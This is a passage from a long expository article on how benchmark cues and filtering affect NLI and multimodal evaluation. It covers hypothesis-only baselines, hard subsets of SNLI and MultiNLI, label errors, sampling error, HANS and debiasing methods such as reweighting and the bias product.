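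A score on B-Clean measures how often the image turns a wrong answer into a right one. A model that ignored the images and repeated the answers it gave without them would score exactly 0%, which is why GPT-5.1 can fall below chance on MicroVQA. Sugawara and colleagues' model scored 4.3% on a four-option test for the same reason. A new model that wasn't part of the cleaning has an advantage, because it could ignore the images and still score 25% on the cleaned MMMU-Pro by guessing, or more if it could exploit cues that the other three had missed. Including it in the cleaning would remove more questions and so change every model's score. Asadi and colleagues say that the scores are only comparable among the models that took part in the cleaning.

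The rule also removes many sound questions. If a four-option question has no cue and three models guess independently, the probability that at least one is right is $1-(3/4)^3$, or 58%. With five options it is 49%. In a benchmark of one or two thousand questions, adding a few more models could leave too few questions for any comparison. The unanimity rule behind WMDP-Bio Robust keeps nearly all questions without cues, but it also keeps many guessable ones.

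Cleaning also tends to increase the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Models are unlikely to match a wrong key without the image, so these questions usually survive. The MMGist pool had 695 questions that none of 12 models answered correctly even with the image. Yuan and colleagues checked them and found that 27.8% were defective.

MMGist's five blind filter models are also among the 27 models that Yuan and colleagues evaluated on it. On average, these five lost 20.8 points between the full pool and MMGist, against 20.2 for the other 22. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 18th to 22nd place, the largest drop of any model, but Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini rose two places. MMGist's rule averages 40 answers from five models, so it depends little on the blind errors of any one of them. The penalty for serving as a filter seems to come less from being in the group than from a rule like B-Clean's, which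 counts each right answer.

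## Checking the subset and reading a score on it

A model's accuracy on a full test set is the average of its accuracies on the easy and hard subsets, weighted by their sizes. If the baseline gets a share $w$ of the items right, then

$$A_{\text{full}} = w\,A_{\text{easy}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{hard}}.$$

This holds for every model, so it offers a quick check on published figures. In the 2018 results for SNLI, DAM scored 92.4% on the easy items and 69.4% on the hard ones. With fastText's accuracy of 67.0% as the weight,

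$$0.670 \times 92.4 + 0.330 \times 69.4 = 84.8,$$

and the published figure is 84.7%, close enough to put down to rounding. The ESIM row for SNLI is 0.2 points out, slightly more than rounding allows.

Solving the equation for $w$ gives the size of the easy subset from any one row. On the matched MultiNLI set, the three models' rows imply that 54.9%, 55.0% and 54.9% of the items are easy, but Gururangan and colleagues reported an accuracy of 53.9% for fastText. The mismatched set shows a similar discrepancy. The three rows agree closely, so the subsets probably came from a slightly different run of fastText. A discrepancy this small is harmless, but one of several percentage points would suggest that somebody had scored the wrong items.

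The equation also shows that the full score is a poor measure of performance on hard items. A model that gains 3 points on SNLI's easy subset and loses 3 on its hard one still improves by a point overall.

Researchers who study robustness often divide a test set into groups and report accuracy on each. The hard subset is one such group, but its membership rule is unusual. Most groups are defined by something a reader can see in the item, such as a negation in the hypothesis, whereas an item belongs to the hard subset because one particular model's answer differed from the recorded label. If someone corrected that label, the item could move to the other subset even though its text stayed the same. This dependence on the label is much of the reason a score on the hard subset is difficult to interpret.

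### Reversed cues

The baseline scores zero on the hard subset because the cues it uses are still there and point to wrong answers. If the subset were the test set with those cues removed, the baseline would score at chance, which is about 33% with three labels.

Suppose 100 hypotheses in a test set contain the word "no", and 80 of them are contradictions, 12 are neutral and 8 are entailed. The baseline predicts "contradiction" whenever the word appears. All 80 contradictions then go into the easy subset, and the 20 items left for the hard subset include no contradictions. The word "no" still predicts the label in the hard subset, but now it predicts that the label is not contradiction.

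These numbers are close to the real ones. Liu and colleagues found that 82.7% of the SNLI training hypotheses with "no" after the first word are contradictions. One of their hard items has a premise about a bare-chested man putting his head and an arm through a toilet seat. The hypothesis, labeled entailment, is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." The word "no" is a cue for contradiction and the phrase "his way" is a cue for neutral, so a model that relies on either will get the item wrong.

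Gururangan and colleagues, who had warned of this effect, suggested balancing cues across labels instead of trying to eliminate them. In the example above, that would mean keeping 8 hypotheses with "no" under each label and discarding the other 76. The word would then carry no information about the label, and a model that relied on it would score at chance instead of zero on those items.

The reversal also appears with a classifier other than fastText. Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018), in *Grounded Textual Entailment*, trained a recurrent neural network on SNLI hypotheses alone. It scored 68.5% on the full test set but only 25.6% on the 3,261-item hard subset, too far below the 33% expected from guessing to be due to chance. These scores imply that it got about 90% of the easy subset right. The two classifiers are quite different, but they evidently learned much the same cues, which mislead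 both on the hard items.

Liu and colleagues split SNLI's test set by word patterns, which shows roughly how much reversed cues lower a full-input model's score. They used patterns that occur with one label at least 80% of the time in the training data. Of the test items, 1,760 contain only patterns that point to the correct label, and 327 contain only patterns that point to a wrong one. (The paper prints these two sizes in the opposite order, but patterns this reliable can't point to a wrong label in five out of six of these items.) The other 7,737 items contain no such pattern or conflicting ones. The paper doesn't report scores on this last group, but we can calculate them by extending the weighted average to three groups.

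| Model | Patterns point to the correct label (%) | No strong pattern, or conflicting ones (%) | Patterns point to a wrong label (%) | fastText's hard subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 97.2 | 82.7 | 58.9 | 69.3 |
| DAM | 97.8 | 84.1 | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| ESIM | 97.7 | 86.1 | 68.2 | 75.2 |
| BERT | 98.2 | 89.6 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| XLNet | 98.0 | 90.0 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| RoBERTa | 98.9 | 90.7 | 75.8 | 82.7 |

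These results are from 2020 and some of the models are now dated, but the pattern is the same for all six. RoBERTa's accuracy is 8 points lower on the middle group than on the first, and another 15 points lower on the group where the patterns mislead. Most of the 23-point gap therefore comes from misleading cues, so treating the whole gap as the help RoBERTa gets from cues would overstate that help. The split is rough, because the middle group must contain many weaker cues. Scores on fastText's hard subset fall between those on the middle and misleading groups, as expected if that subset mixes misleading items with items on which fastText merely guessed wrong.

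### A gap without a shortcut

According to Liu and colleagues, an ideally unbiased model should score about the same on easy and hard items. This seems too strict, because a reader who uses the premise properly can also score differently on the two.

Suppose a reader understands every sentence in the earlier example of 100 hypotheses containing "no". For 80% of the items under each label, the premise determines the answer. For the other 20%, the premise is vague and fits all three labels equally well. The reader knows that 80% of these hypotheses are contradictions, so they answer "contradiction" whenever the premise is vague. They get all 80 contradictions right, and 16 of the other 20 items. Although they take every premise into account, they score 100% on the easy subset and 80% on the hard one.

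A second reader ignores any hints in the hypothesis and picks a label at random when the premise is vague. This reader scores about 87% on both subsets, which closes the gap but lowers overall accuracy from 96% to 87%. Requiring equal scores therefore means requiring the reader to ignore information that improves the answers.

The first reader is treating the hypothesis as prior evidence, in the sense of Bayes' rule:

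$$\frac{P(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{premise, hypothesis})}{P(\text{other} \mid \text{premise, hypothesis})} = \frac{P(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{hypothesis})}{P(\text{other} \mid \text{hypothesis})} \times \frac{P(\text{premise} \mid \text{contradiction, hypothesis})}{P(\text{premise} \mid \text{other, hypothesis})}.$$

The first factor on the right is 4 for these hypotheses. Suppose a premise is three times as likely to occur with one of the other labels as with contradiction. The second factor is then 1/3, and the odds are still 4 to 3 in favor of contradiction. Answering "contradiction" is right 57% of the time in such cases, and every error is on a hard item.

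A competent reader sometimes needs a prior, because annotators disagree about a good many items, and on those the premise does not settle which label the dataset records. If annotators applied the labels consistently, a vague premise would mean "neutral" and the reader would not need a prior. A more serious worry about the prior is that it describes SNLI's crowdworkers. A reader who applied it to sentences from another source would make avoidable mistakes, even though it was the best policy on SNLI.

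The two explanations of a gap predict different errors. A reader who falls back on the prior only when the premise is unclear will get the unclear hard items wrong and the clear ones right, while a model that follows cues instead of the premise will get clear ones wrong too. Scoring models separately on the hard items that annotators agreed about should therefore help tell the two explanations apart. For SNLI this requires no new annotation, because every test item already has labels from several people.

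### Wrong labels

An item can also be hard because its recorded label is wrong. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (Snijders, Kiela and Margatina, 2023) gives an example from SNLI's training data. The premise describes a man sitting in a beached canoe by a lake, the hypothesis is "a man is sitting outside", and the recorded label is neutral. A hypothesis-only baseline would probably answer "entailment", since "outside" is one of the five words most typical of that label in SNLI. That answer is correct but doesn't match the recorded label, so in a test set this item would count as hard. A full-input model that understood both sentences would also answer "entailment" and lose a point on the hard subset.

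A calculation with made-up but plausible numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, and that the baseline finds the true label 69% of the time and otherwise picks each of the two remaining labels equally often. If an item's recorded label is correct, the baseline matches it with probability 0.69. If the recorded label is wrong, the baseline matches it only by making the same mistake, with probability 0.155. For 10,000 items this gives:

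| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 6,555 | 2,945 | 9,500 |
| Wrong label | 78 | 422 | 500 |
| Share with a wrong label | 1.2% | 12.5% | 5.0% |

The baseline's measured accuracy would be 66.3%, close to fastText's on SNLI. A model that always gives the true label would score 98.8% on the easy subset and 87.5% on the hard one, a gap of about 11 points without using any shortcut. The gaps for DAM, ESIM and DIIN on SNLI were roughly twice as large.

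The calculation assumes that wrong labels are unrelated to cues, which may be false. A worker trying to write a contradiction may add a negation but produce a sentence that is actually neutral. If the item keeps its intended label, the cue matches the wrong label, the baseline's prediction is scored as correct, and the item goes into the easy subset. If the baseline matched wrong labels as often as correct ones, both subsets would contain the same share of errors, and a perfect model would score the same on each.

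Le Bras and colleagues saw something like this with artificial data. They gave most points an extra feature that revealed the class, then flipped the labels of some of those points. AFLite removed most of the flipped points along with the predictable ones, presumably because the extra feature agreed with the flipped label.

### Relabeling studies

Only human relabeling can establish whether label errors concentrate in SNLI's hard subset, and the check by Vu and colleagues comes closest to testing this directly. They drew 527 pairs at random from the SNLI test set, 176 of them hard, and at least two annotators judged each pair. They rejected, for example, the label "entailment" for a premise about a muzzled greyhound running around a track and the hypothesis that it is racing other dogs. They found wrong labels mostly among pairs labeled "contradiction". Some of these may reflect a disagreement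 about definitions, because SNLI's workers also used "contradiction" for sentences that have little to do with each other.

Vu and colleagues report wrong labels for 7% of entailment, 16% of contradiction and 2% of neutral items in the whole sample, and for 6%, 10% and 1% in the hard part. The 1% can't be a share of the hard neutral items, because the sample has only 58 of them and one wrong label would already be 1.7%. The lower figures for the hard part therefore may not mean that its labels are slightly cleaner.

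The percentages make sense if each is a share of all sampled items with that label, both easy and hard. In that case, about 30 of the 176 hard items (17%) and about 14 of the 351 easy items (4%) were mislabeled. This would also fit the paper's remark that hard items more often have labels that would be wrong given the original photograph. Taking the percentages at face value contradicts that remark.

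If the reconstruction is right, a perfect model would show a gap of about 13 points on SNLI and score only about 83% on the hard subset. RoBERTa had reached 84.7% by 2019. Either the 17% estimate is too high, which is quite possible with 176 items, or models trained on SNLI have learned to reproduce some of its mistakes, or both. In any of these cases, shortcuts may account for very little of the difference between RoBERTa's score and 100%.

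A second check in the same paper covers about 200 hard items on which adding the photograph changed a model's answer from right to wrong. Two authors judged 12.6% of the labels wrong. These items are too unusual to represent the whole subset, but the figure shows that wrong labels are not rare there.

Other evidence comes from items that full-input models get wrong. Snijders and colleagues trained RoBERTa on items from several NLI datasets and called an item "impossible" if the model's average confidence in the recorded label stayed at or below 25% during training. They found that impossible items from SNLI were more prone to label errors or often had no clear answer. *MERGE* (2025) found only 16 SNLI problems and 14 MultiNLI problems that every model tested got wrong, and annotators had disagreed strongly on two thirds of these. In one premise, a man and a woman are signing copies of books,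 and the hypothesis is that they are signing their latest novel. Three of five annotators chose entailment, since people usually sign books they wrote, but the premise doesn't establish that the novel is their latest.

The ten-point drop in human accuracy on the SNLI data that AFLite filtered is consistent with this, although the filter's input included the premise. Le Bras and colleagues computed the human scores from the five labels that SNLI's annotators had given each item. Weaker filters, based on ESIM and BERT, lowered these scores by only about 6 and 8 points.

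Disagreement doesn't always mean the recorded label is wrong. ChaosNLI has labels from 100 people for each item, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) rescored language models on it using the majority's label instead of the original one. Average accuracy rose by more than five points on the MultiNLI items, with some models gaining more than ten, but changed little on the SNLI items. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family in 2024, stayed below 70% on both sets. So the majority vote corrected a fair number of MultiNLI labels, but most of the difficulty remained.

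*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a better way to separate errors from legitimate disagreement. Annotators first give a label and explain it. In a second round, they judge whether each explanation makes sense, including their own. A label counts as an error if none of its explanations is accepted by the annotator who wrote it. For example, one hypothesis states that newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5. In the first round, it received two explanations for neutral and one each for entailment and contradiction. One annotator pointed out that the text mentions how low the price may be, but not how high. In the second round, only the two neutral explanations were accepted by the annotators who wrote them, so the other two labels counted as errors.

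### Sampling error

Hard subsets are smaller than the test sets they come from, so scores on them are noisier. For a model with true accuracy $p$ on items like these, 95% of measured scores on $n$ items will fall within about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of $p$. At 80% accuracy, this is 1.4 points either way for 3,200 items, about the size of SNLI's hard subset. For 371 items, the size of the hard set that Liu and colleagues made from the mismatched MultiNLI development set, it is 4 points either way. A margin of one point would take about 6,100 items.

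The gaps of 20 points or more in the 2018 results are far outside this range, but differences between models with similar scores often aren't. For example, RoBERTa scored 81.4% on the 371 items and XLNet scored 78.2%, a difference of 12 items.

Since both models answered the same questions, the right comparison uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. The paper doesn't give the number of such items. If there were 50, and RoBERTa got 31 of them right and XLNet 19, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.7 points, so a lead of 3.2 could be luck. If there were only 20, with 16 in RoBERTa's favor, the same lead would be fairly convincing. Published tables rarely include enough information for this calculation, which is a good reason to release the individual answers along with the scores.

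These margins show how much results could vary with another sample of items sorted by the same classifier. They don't cover the choice of baseline, and retraining the classifier would change which items end up in the subset.

### Checks to run

Human relabeling is the most informative check, but it takes the most time. In the first round of *VariErr NLI*, each annotator spent about 26 hours on 500 items. At that rate, SNLI's whole hard subset would take about 170 hours per person. A sample is usually enough. If 12.5% of the hard labels and 1.2% of the easy ones were really wrong, 200 items from each subset would include about 25 wrong labels among the hard items and two or three among the easy ones. The annotators should see the items mixed together, without knowing which are hard. The share of hard labels they find correct gives a ceiling for the hard score, because even a model that always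 finds the true label is marked wrong on the mislabeled items.

If annotators still disagree after a second look, the item may have no single correct label. For such items, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more annotations and scoring models on how well they predict the distribution of human answers.

Label balance is easy to check. A baseline that favors one label will leave too few items with that label in the hard subset, which can shift a model's overall score because some labels are harder than others. SNLI's hard subset is nearly balanced. Vu and colleagues counted 1,058 entailment, 1,135 contradiction and 1,068 neutral items in it. BiMPM, a strong full-input model of the time, scored 80.4%, 77.6% and 59.4% on these labels, respectively. Giving the labels the same weights as in the full test set would change its overall hard score by less than 0.1 points. But if half of the hard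 items had been neutral, its overall score would have been more than 3 points lower with the same accuracy on each label.

Other features of the items are also worth comparing. Vu and colleagues found that hard pairs contain more antonyms and fewer pronouns than the test set as a whole, but only by 1 to 3 percentage points.

Random subsets of the same size as the hard subset show the effect of using a smaller test set. On average, a model scores the same on them as on the full test set, so for accuracy they mainly show how much the score varies between draws. They are more useful for quantities with no simple formula, such as a change in the ranking of several models, or the vision-blind gap that Brown and colleagues checked with random subsets on VSI-Bench. Drawing the random subsets with the same label mix as the hard subset also rules out label balance as an explanation. If the hard subset's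 result still differs clearly from the random subsets' results, the difference comes from how its items were selected, though this doesn't show which property of the items was selected for.

To find that out, one can build a comparison subset from the errors of a weak model that sees the full input. The weak model should be about as accurate as the hypothesis-only baseline, so that the two hard subsets are similar in size. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, mislabeled items would be concentrated among its errors, as they are among the baseline's, and so would items that are difficult or ambiguous for everyone. If other models show the same gap on both subsets, there is little reason to blame cues in the hypothesis. A clearly larger gap on the hypothesis-only subset would be evidence that those cues matter.

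A weak model trained on SNLI in the usual way would also learn the hypothesis cues, so its errors would overlap heavily with the baseline's. A better choice would be a model that measures only word overlap between premise and hypothesis, or one trained on data in which the hypothesis cues are balanced across labels. Reporting how many items the two hard subsets share would let readers judge how independent the comparison is.

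Snijders and colleagues did something similar for a different purpose. They trained a full-input model on the test items themselves and sorted the items by the model's confidence in the recorded label. RoBERTa models trained on 4,000 other items then scored 95.0% on the easiest SNLI items, 67.7% and 44.6% on the next two groups, and 17.2% on the "impossible" ones. The last score is well below chance, even though both the sorting model and the scored models saw the premise. A full-input model's below-chance score on a hypothesis-only hard subset is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on hypothesis cues, unless the same model does better on a comparison subset.

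## Whether one baseline's subset exposes other shortcuts

Even with perfect labels, a hard subset reflects the errors of a single baseline. The claim that a good score on one shows resistance to shortcuts in general could mean two things. Models that score high on one hard subset may also tend to score high on other robustness tests, or changing a model to raise its score on one hard subset may raise its scores on the other tests too. Evidence for the first isn't evidence for the second, just as finding that pupils who do well in French also tend to do well in algebra doesn't show that extra French lessons would improve their algebra.

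### Cues that no hypothesis-only model can find

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, altered SNLI in two ways to show how much a partial-input baseline can miss. For one version, they made three copies of every item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" appears once each with the premises "Entailment", "Neutral" and "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance because it gets the same sentence with three conflicting labels, while a full-input model only has to read the label off the premise.

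A hard subset built from this dataset would contain about two thirds of the items. The full-input model would score 100% on both the hard and easy subsets, so its easy-hard gap would be zero even though it relies entirely on a shortcut.

A premise-only baseline would expose this trick at once. Feng and colleagues therefore made another version, in which they added one code word to the premise and one to the hypothesis. The two words together determine the label:

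| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label occurs once in every row and once in every column. If the nine combinations are equally common, then for a premise word $p$, a hypothesis word $h$ and a label $y$,

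$$P(y \mid p) = P(y \mid h) = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad P(y \mid p, h) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The two words together determine the label, but either one alone gives no information about it. A hypothesis-only model could still use SNLI's ordinary cues, because the original sentences remain. Feng and colleagues also describe a dataset that consists of only the nine combinations. No partial-input baseline can beat chance on it, but a full-input model can label every example correctly.

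### One extra word

These datasets are artificial, so they show only that such cues are possible. Feng and colleagues looked for them in SNLI by giving a hypothesis-only BERT one more word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.10% to 74.6%, while a BERT given the whole premise reached 88.28%.

In one of their examples, the premise describes a young boy smiling at the camera and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The model wrongly answered entailment when it saw only the hypothesis, but correctly answered contradiction when the word "camera" was added. Among the training examples that the model represented most similarly to this one, several paired a premise ending in "camera" with a hypothesis about a crying child, and all of these were labeled contradiction.

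Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word appears useless to a person. That seems debatable. People tend to smile at cameras, and in another example, where the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys, the train could be a toy. Some of the gain may therefore come from a little real evidence in the premise. Either way, the association involves both sentences, so a hypothesis-only baseline can't detect it.

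According to Feng and colleagues, the model with the extra word solves 15% of the hard examples. This is a net figure, since the hypothesis-only model gets 29.9% of the test items wrong and the extra word raises accuracy by 4.5 points, which is 15% of 29.9. On SNLI's 9,824 test items, the gain is about 440 items. The new model may have solved 440 hard items and missed no easy ones, or solved 900 hard items and missed 460 easy ones, so it solved at least 15% of the hard examples.

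Another copy of the hypothesis-only model, trained with a different random seed, would almost certainly solve some of the hard items. If retraining turned 5% of all test items from wrong to right and another 5% from right to wrong, the new copy would solve about 17% of the hard subset with the same overall accuracy and no extra information. The number of hard items a model solves is therefore weak evidence that it has found another shortcut. The net change across all test items, gains minus losses, is better evidence because changes of this kind largely cancel out.

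Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, observed this kind of cancellation in a choices-only test of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When he reran both through a different provider, about one answer in fifteen changed, but neither model's accuracy moved by more than 0.2 points. Retrained models could differ more than these unchanged ones, but in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI had a standard deviation of only 0.18 points over six training runs. Feng and colleagues report no repeated runs, but a gain of 4.5 points is very unlikely to be due to the random seed.

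### Two hard subsets for the same kind of cue

The hypothesis-only cues themselves allow a milder test of whether hard subsets agree. In *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues defined a hard subset by explicit word patterns instead of a classifier's errors. A pattern consists of up to three words, with gaps allowed between them. In SNLI, for example, hypotheses that contain "dog", any one word, and then "sleeping" are contradictions 97.5% of the time. A pattern counts as a cue if it occurs in at least 50 training items and the share of those items with its most common label exceeds a threshold $\lambda$:

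$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{pattern}) = \frac{\text{items with the pattern and the label}}{\text{items with the pattern}} > \lambda.$$

A higher threshold leaves fewer but more reliable patterns. Liu and colleagues chose 0.8 for SNLI and 0.7 for MultiNLI, where the patterns are generally weaker. The 327 hard SNLI items are those that contain only patterns pointing to a wrong label.

The six models that Liu and colleagues tested on SNLI ranked in the same order on fastText's hard subset and on the pattern-defined one: InferSent, DAM, ESIM, BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa. The agreement can't come mainly from shared items. Even if all 327 pattern-defined items were in fastText's subset, they would make up only a tenth of it, and removing them would raise RoBERTa's score on fastText's subset by less than a point.

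However, the six models also come in this order on the full SNLI test set, so the two subsets would agree on the ranking even if they measured only general accuracy. The subsets also draw on similar cues, since a classifier that used only the patterns reached 64.4% on SNLI, close to fastText's 67.2% in the same experiments. To learn anything about other shortcuts, we need a test built around a different cue.

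### HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS, the best-known test of this kind, around three rules of thumb that a model could use to recognise entailment. All three require comparing the hypothesis with the premise, so no hypothesis-only baseline could learn them.

| Rule of thumb | A premise entails | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
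| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

McCoy and colleagues built HANS from sentence templates rather than from items that some model got wrong. For each rule, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 items from each template. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence is plausible, because a model could otherwise reject absurd hypotheses without looking at the premise. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

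Training on MultiNLI encourages models to learn these rules. Among the training items whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 support the lexical overlap rule and 261 contradict it. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including DAM, ESIM and BERT. All four were nearly always correct on items where the rules give the right answer, but in most cases scored below 10% where the rules give the wrong one. BERT got 39% of the items about joined subjects right (if the actor and the doctor saw the artist, it doesn't follow that the actor saw the doctor), but none of those that swap subject and object. A model that always answers "entailment" scores exactly 50% on HANS as a whole, so an overall score near 50% usually means that the model is relying on the rules.

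### Why scores on different tests correlate

In *An Empirical Study*, the follow-up to *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues ran ten models on HANS, both kinds of hypothesis-only hard subset, and several other robustness tests. They trained each model on MultiNLI three times and calculated how scores on the tests correlated across the 30 runs. HANS correlated most strongly with two other tests that involve both sentences, one of which swaps the premise and the hypothesis. The table gives median scores on four of the tests. "Pattern-hard" is the hard subset of the mismatched MultiNLI set from *HypoNLI*.

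| Model | MultiNLI (%) | SNLI-hard (%) | Pattern-hard (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 70.5 | 52.1 | 55.3 | 53.9 |
| InferSent with ELMo | 72.5 | 48.6 | 59.8 | 55.2 |
| DAM | 70.3 | 55.0 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| ESIM | 77.3 | 55.1 | 66.3 | 49.8 |
| BERT, base | 83.5 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 63.8 |
| BERT, large | 85.7 | 74.7 | 75.5 | 70.4 |
| XLNet, base | 86.6 | 73.1 | 77.9 | 71.2 |
| XLNet, large | 89.3 | 78.8 | 81.7 | 76.7 |
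| RoBERTa, base | 87.4 | 76.6 | 80.9 | 72.0 |
| RoBERTa, large | 89.9 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 80.0 |

The correlation between SNLI-hard and HANS, calculated from these medians, is 0.94. This gives only limited support to the idea that a model less affected by hypothesis cues is also less affected by word overlap. SNLI-hard correlates no more strongly with pattern-hard than with HANS, even though pattern-hard targets the same kind of cue as SNLI-hard. It correlates slightly more strongly (0.97) with plain accuracy on MultiNLI, which targets no cue.

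General ability is enough to explain a correlation between models' scores on two such subsets. Suppose that each model solves a share $a$ of all items properly and follows some cue on the rest. If two tests contain different cues that always mislead, the model scores $a$ on both. Across models of different ability, the two scores would correlate perfectly even if the cues were unrelated.

One way to check is to remove the part of each score that MultiNLI accuracy predicts and see whether the remainders still correlate. For SNLI-hard and HANS, the remaining correlation is about 0.37, which is too small to distinguish from zero with ten models. Using all 30 runs doesn't help much, because they are three runs each of the same ten models.

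Much of the raw correlation also comes from the difference between the four older models and the six pretrained ones. Among the four older models, the ranking on HANS is exactly the reverse of the ranking on SNLI-hard. This probably means little, since all four score within about five points of 50% on HANS. But it shows that the overall correlation doesn't reliably predict smaller differences between similar models.

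A single model can also be much weaker against one cue than another. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) compared an ordinary BERT with versions trained against known cues. On MultiNLI-hard, the ordinary model scored only 4 points below the paper's estimate of the best achievable result, but the paper describes it as more vulnerable to word overlap in HANS. Testing it only on MultiNLI-hard would not have revealed this larger weakness.

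### Training against one cue

If resistance to shortcuts were a single ability, training a model to resist one cue should help it resist others. Liu and colleagues tested this with BERT and three kinds of cue, which were word overlap, hypothesis cues and sentence length. For each cue, they trained a bias-only model, which can use only that cue, and then used its predictions in one of two ways while training BERT.

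Reweighting gives each training item the weight $1 - b_i$, where $b_i$ is the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label of item $i$. Items that the cue already solves then count for little. The other method, the bias product, comes from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019). During training, it combines BERT's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ with those of the bias-only model $\mathbf{b}$:

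$$\hat{\mathbf{p}} = \text{softmax}(\log \mathbf{p} + \log \mathbf{b}).$$

Learning what $\mathbf{b}$ already contributes does little to reduce the training loss, so training pushes BERT to learn something else. The researchers then test BERT alone, without the bias-only model.

| Training | SNLI-hard (%) | Pattern-hard (%) | HANS (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 72.2 | 73.9 | 63.8 | 83.5 |
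| Against word overlap, reweighting | 70.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 | 84.2 |
| Against word overlap, bias product | 71.4 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 82.8 |
| Against hypothesis cues, reweighting | 72.6 | 74.7 | 65.7 | 84.3 |
| Against hypothesis cues, bias product | 71.8 | 73.0 | 63.8 | 83.3 |
| Against length, reweighting | 72.6 | 75.2 | 56.9 | 80.3 |
| Against length, bias product | 72.3 | 73.3 | 59.5 | 80.9 |
| Ensemble of the three reweighted models | 72.6 | 73.9 | 72.5 | 84.5 |

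Using the bias product to train against word overlap raised the HANS score by 7.2 points, but lowered the SNLI-hard score by 0.8 and the pattern-hard score by 3.8. Both drops could be noise, since the margin of error is about 1.5 points on SNLI-hard and more than 4 on pattern-hard, which has 371 items, but neither score shows any sign of improvement. HANS scores are not very stable either. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* reports a HANS score of 67.9% with the same method and type of model, about 3 points lower than the score here.

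The results for hypothesis cues are harder to interpret. Neither method changed the SNLI-hard score by more than 0.4 points or the pattern-hard score by more than 0.9. The HANS score stayed the same with one method and rose by 1.9 points with the other. Because the training hardly raised the two hard-subset scores it targeted, the results can't show whether a larger gain there would have carried over to HANS. The mismatch between the MultiNLI training data and the SNLI test items may partly explain the small change on SNLI-hard, but not the one on pattern-hard, which comes from MultiNLI. BERT may have had little to gain, as its shortfall of only 4 points on MultiNLI-hard also suggests.

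Training against hypothesis cues did help on one other test, a set of about 650 items on which single words and word pairs are strongly misleading. With the bias product, BERT's score on this set rose from 65.4% to 68.9%. The gain could plausibly be transfer, because the classifier that selected those items also used words from the hypothesis, but it is about the size of the margin of error.

Training against sentence length lowered the HANS score by 4 to 7 points. Multiplying the weights for all three cues during a single training run lowered it further, to 54.6%. The best overall result came from training three models separately, one against each cue, and combining their predictions. This was the only way Liu and colleagues got one system to do well on both SNLI-hard and HANS.

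*Learning from others' mistakes* describes a more general approach that trains BERT to learn what TinyBERT, a small, weak NLI model, doesn't. TinyBERT takes the place of a model of one known cue. On the HANS items where the subsequence rule fails, BERT's average accuracy rose from 10.0% to 35.7%, and where the constituent rule fails, it rose from 17.8% to 53.5%. Accuracy where the rules work fell from over 99% to between 72% and 86%. Scores on the items where the rules fail varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 11 points.

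On the hard mismatched MultiNLI set, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.6%. The method may still have had some effect on the use of hypothesis cues. Accuracy on the ordinary mismatched development set fell by 3.7 points, so accuracy on easy items must have fallen by roughly 6 points if the two sets are comparable. The gap between easy and hard items therefore probably narrowed, but because of a loss on easy items rather than a gain on hard ones.

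Scores on different tests have also risen together in some cases. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports that a BERT trained on a newly generated, debiased version of MultiNLI improved on both hard MultiNLI sets and on HANS. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports gains of 4.8 points on SNLI-hard and 7.4 points on HANS. These results show that one method can deal with several cues, and new training data could easily weaken several at once, but they don't show that removing one cue makes a model less dependent on another. To show that, researchers would have to train against a single cue and find higher scores on both its own test and a test for an unrelated cue.

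### Stronger baselines on filtered benchmarks

Filtered benchmarks offer a different kind of evidence. If removing the items that one baseline solves also removed most other shortcuts, there should be few left for a stronger baseline to exploit.

*SWAG* is the classic case against this. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) collected 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video, each with one ending from a real caption and three that a language model wrote. They used adversarial filtering to make the false endings hard to spot. In each round, they trained an ensemble of four small models to tell real endings from generated ones, then replaced the false endings it easily recognised with ones that fooled it. The ensemble mostly used style, such as length, word choice and how predictable the wording was, and its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. The best NLI models of the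 time scored below 60% on the finished dataset, and humans scored 88%.

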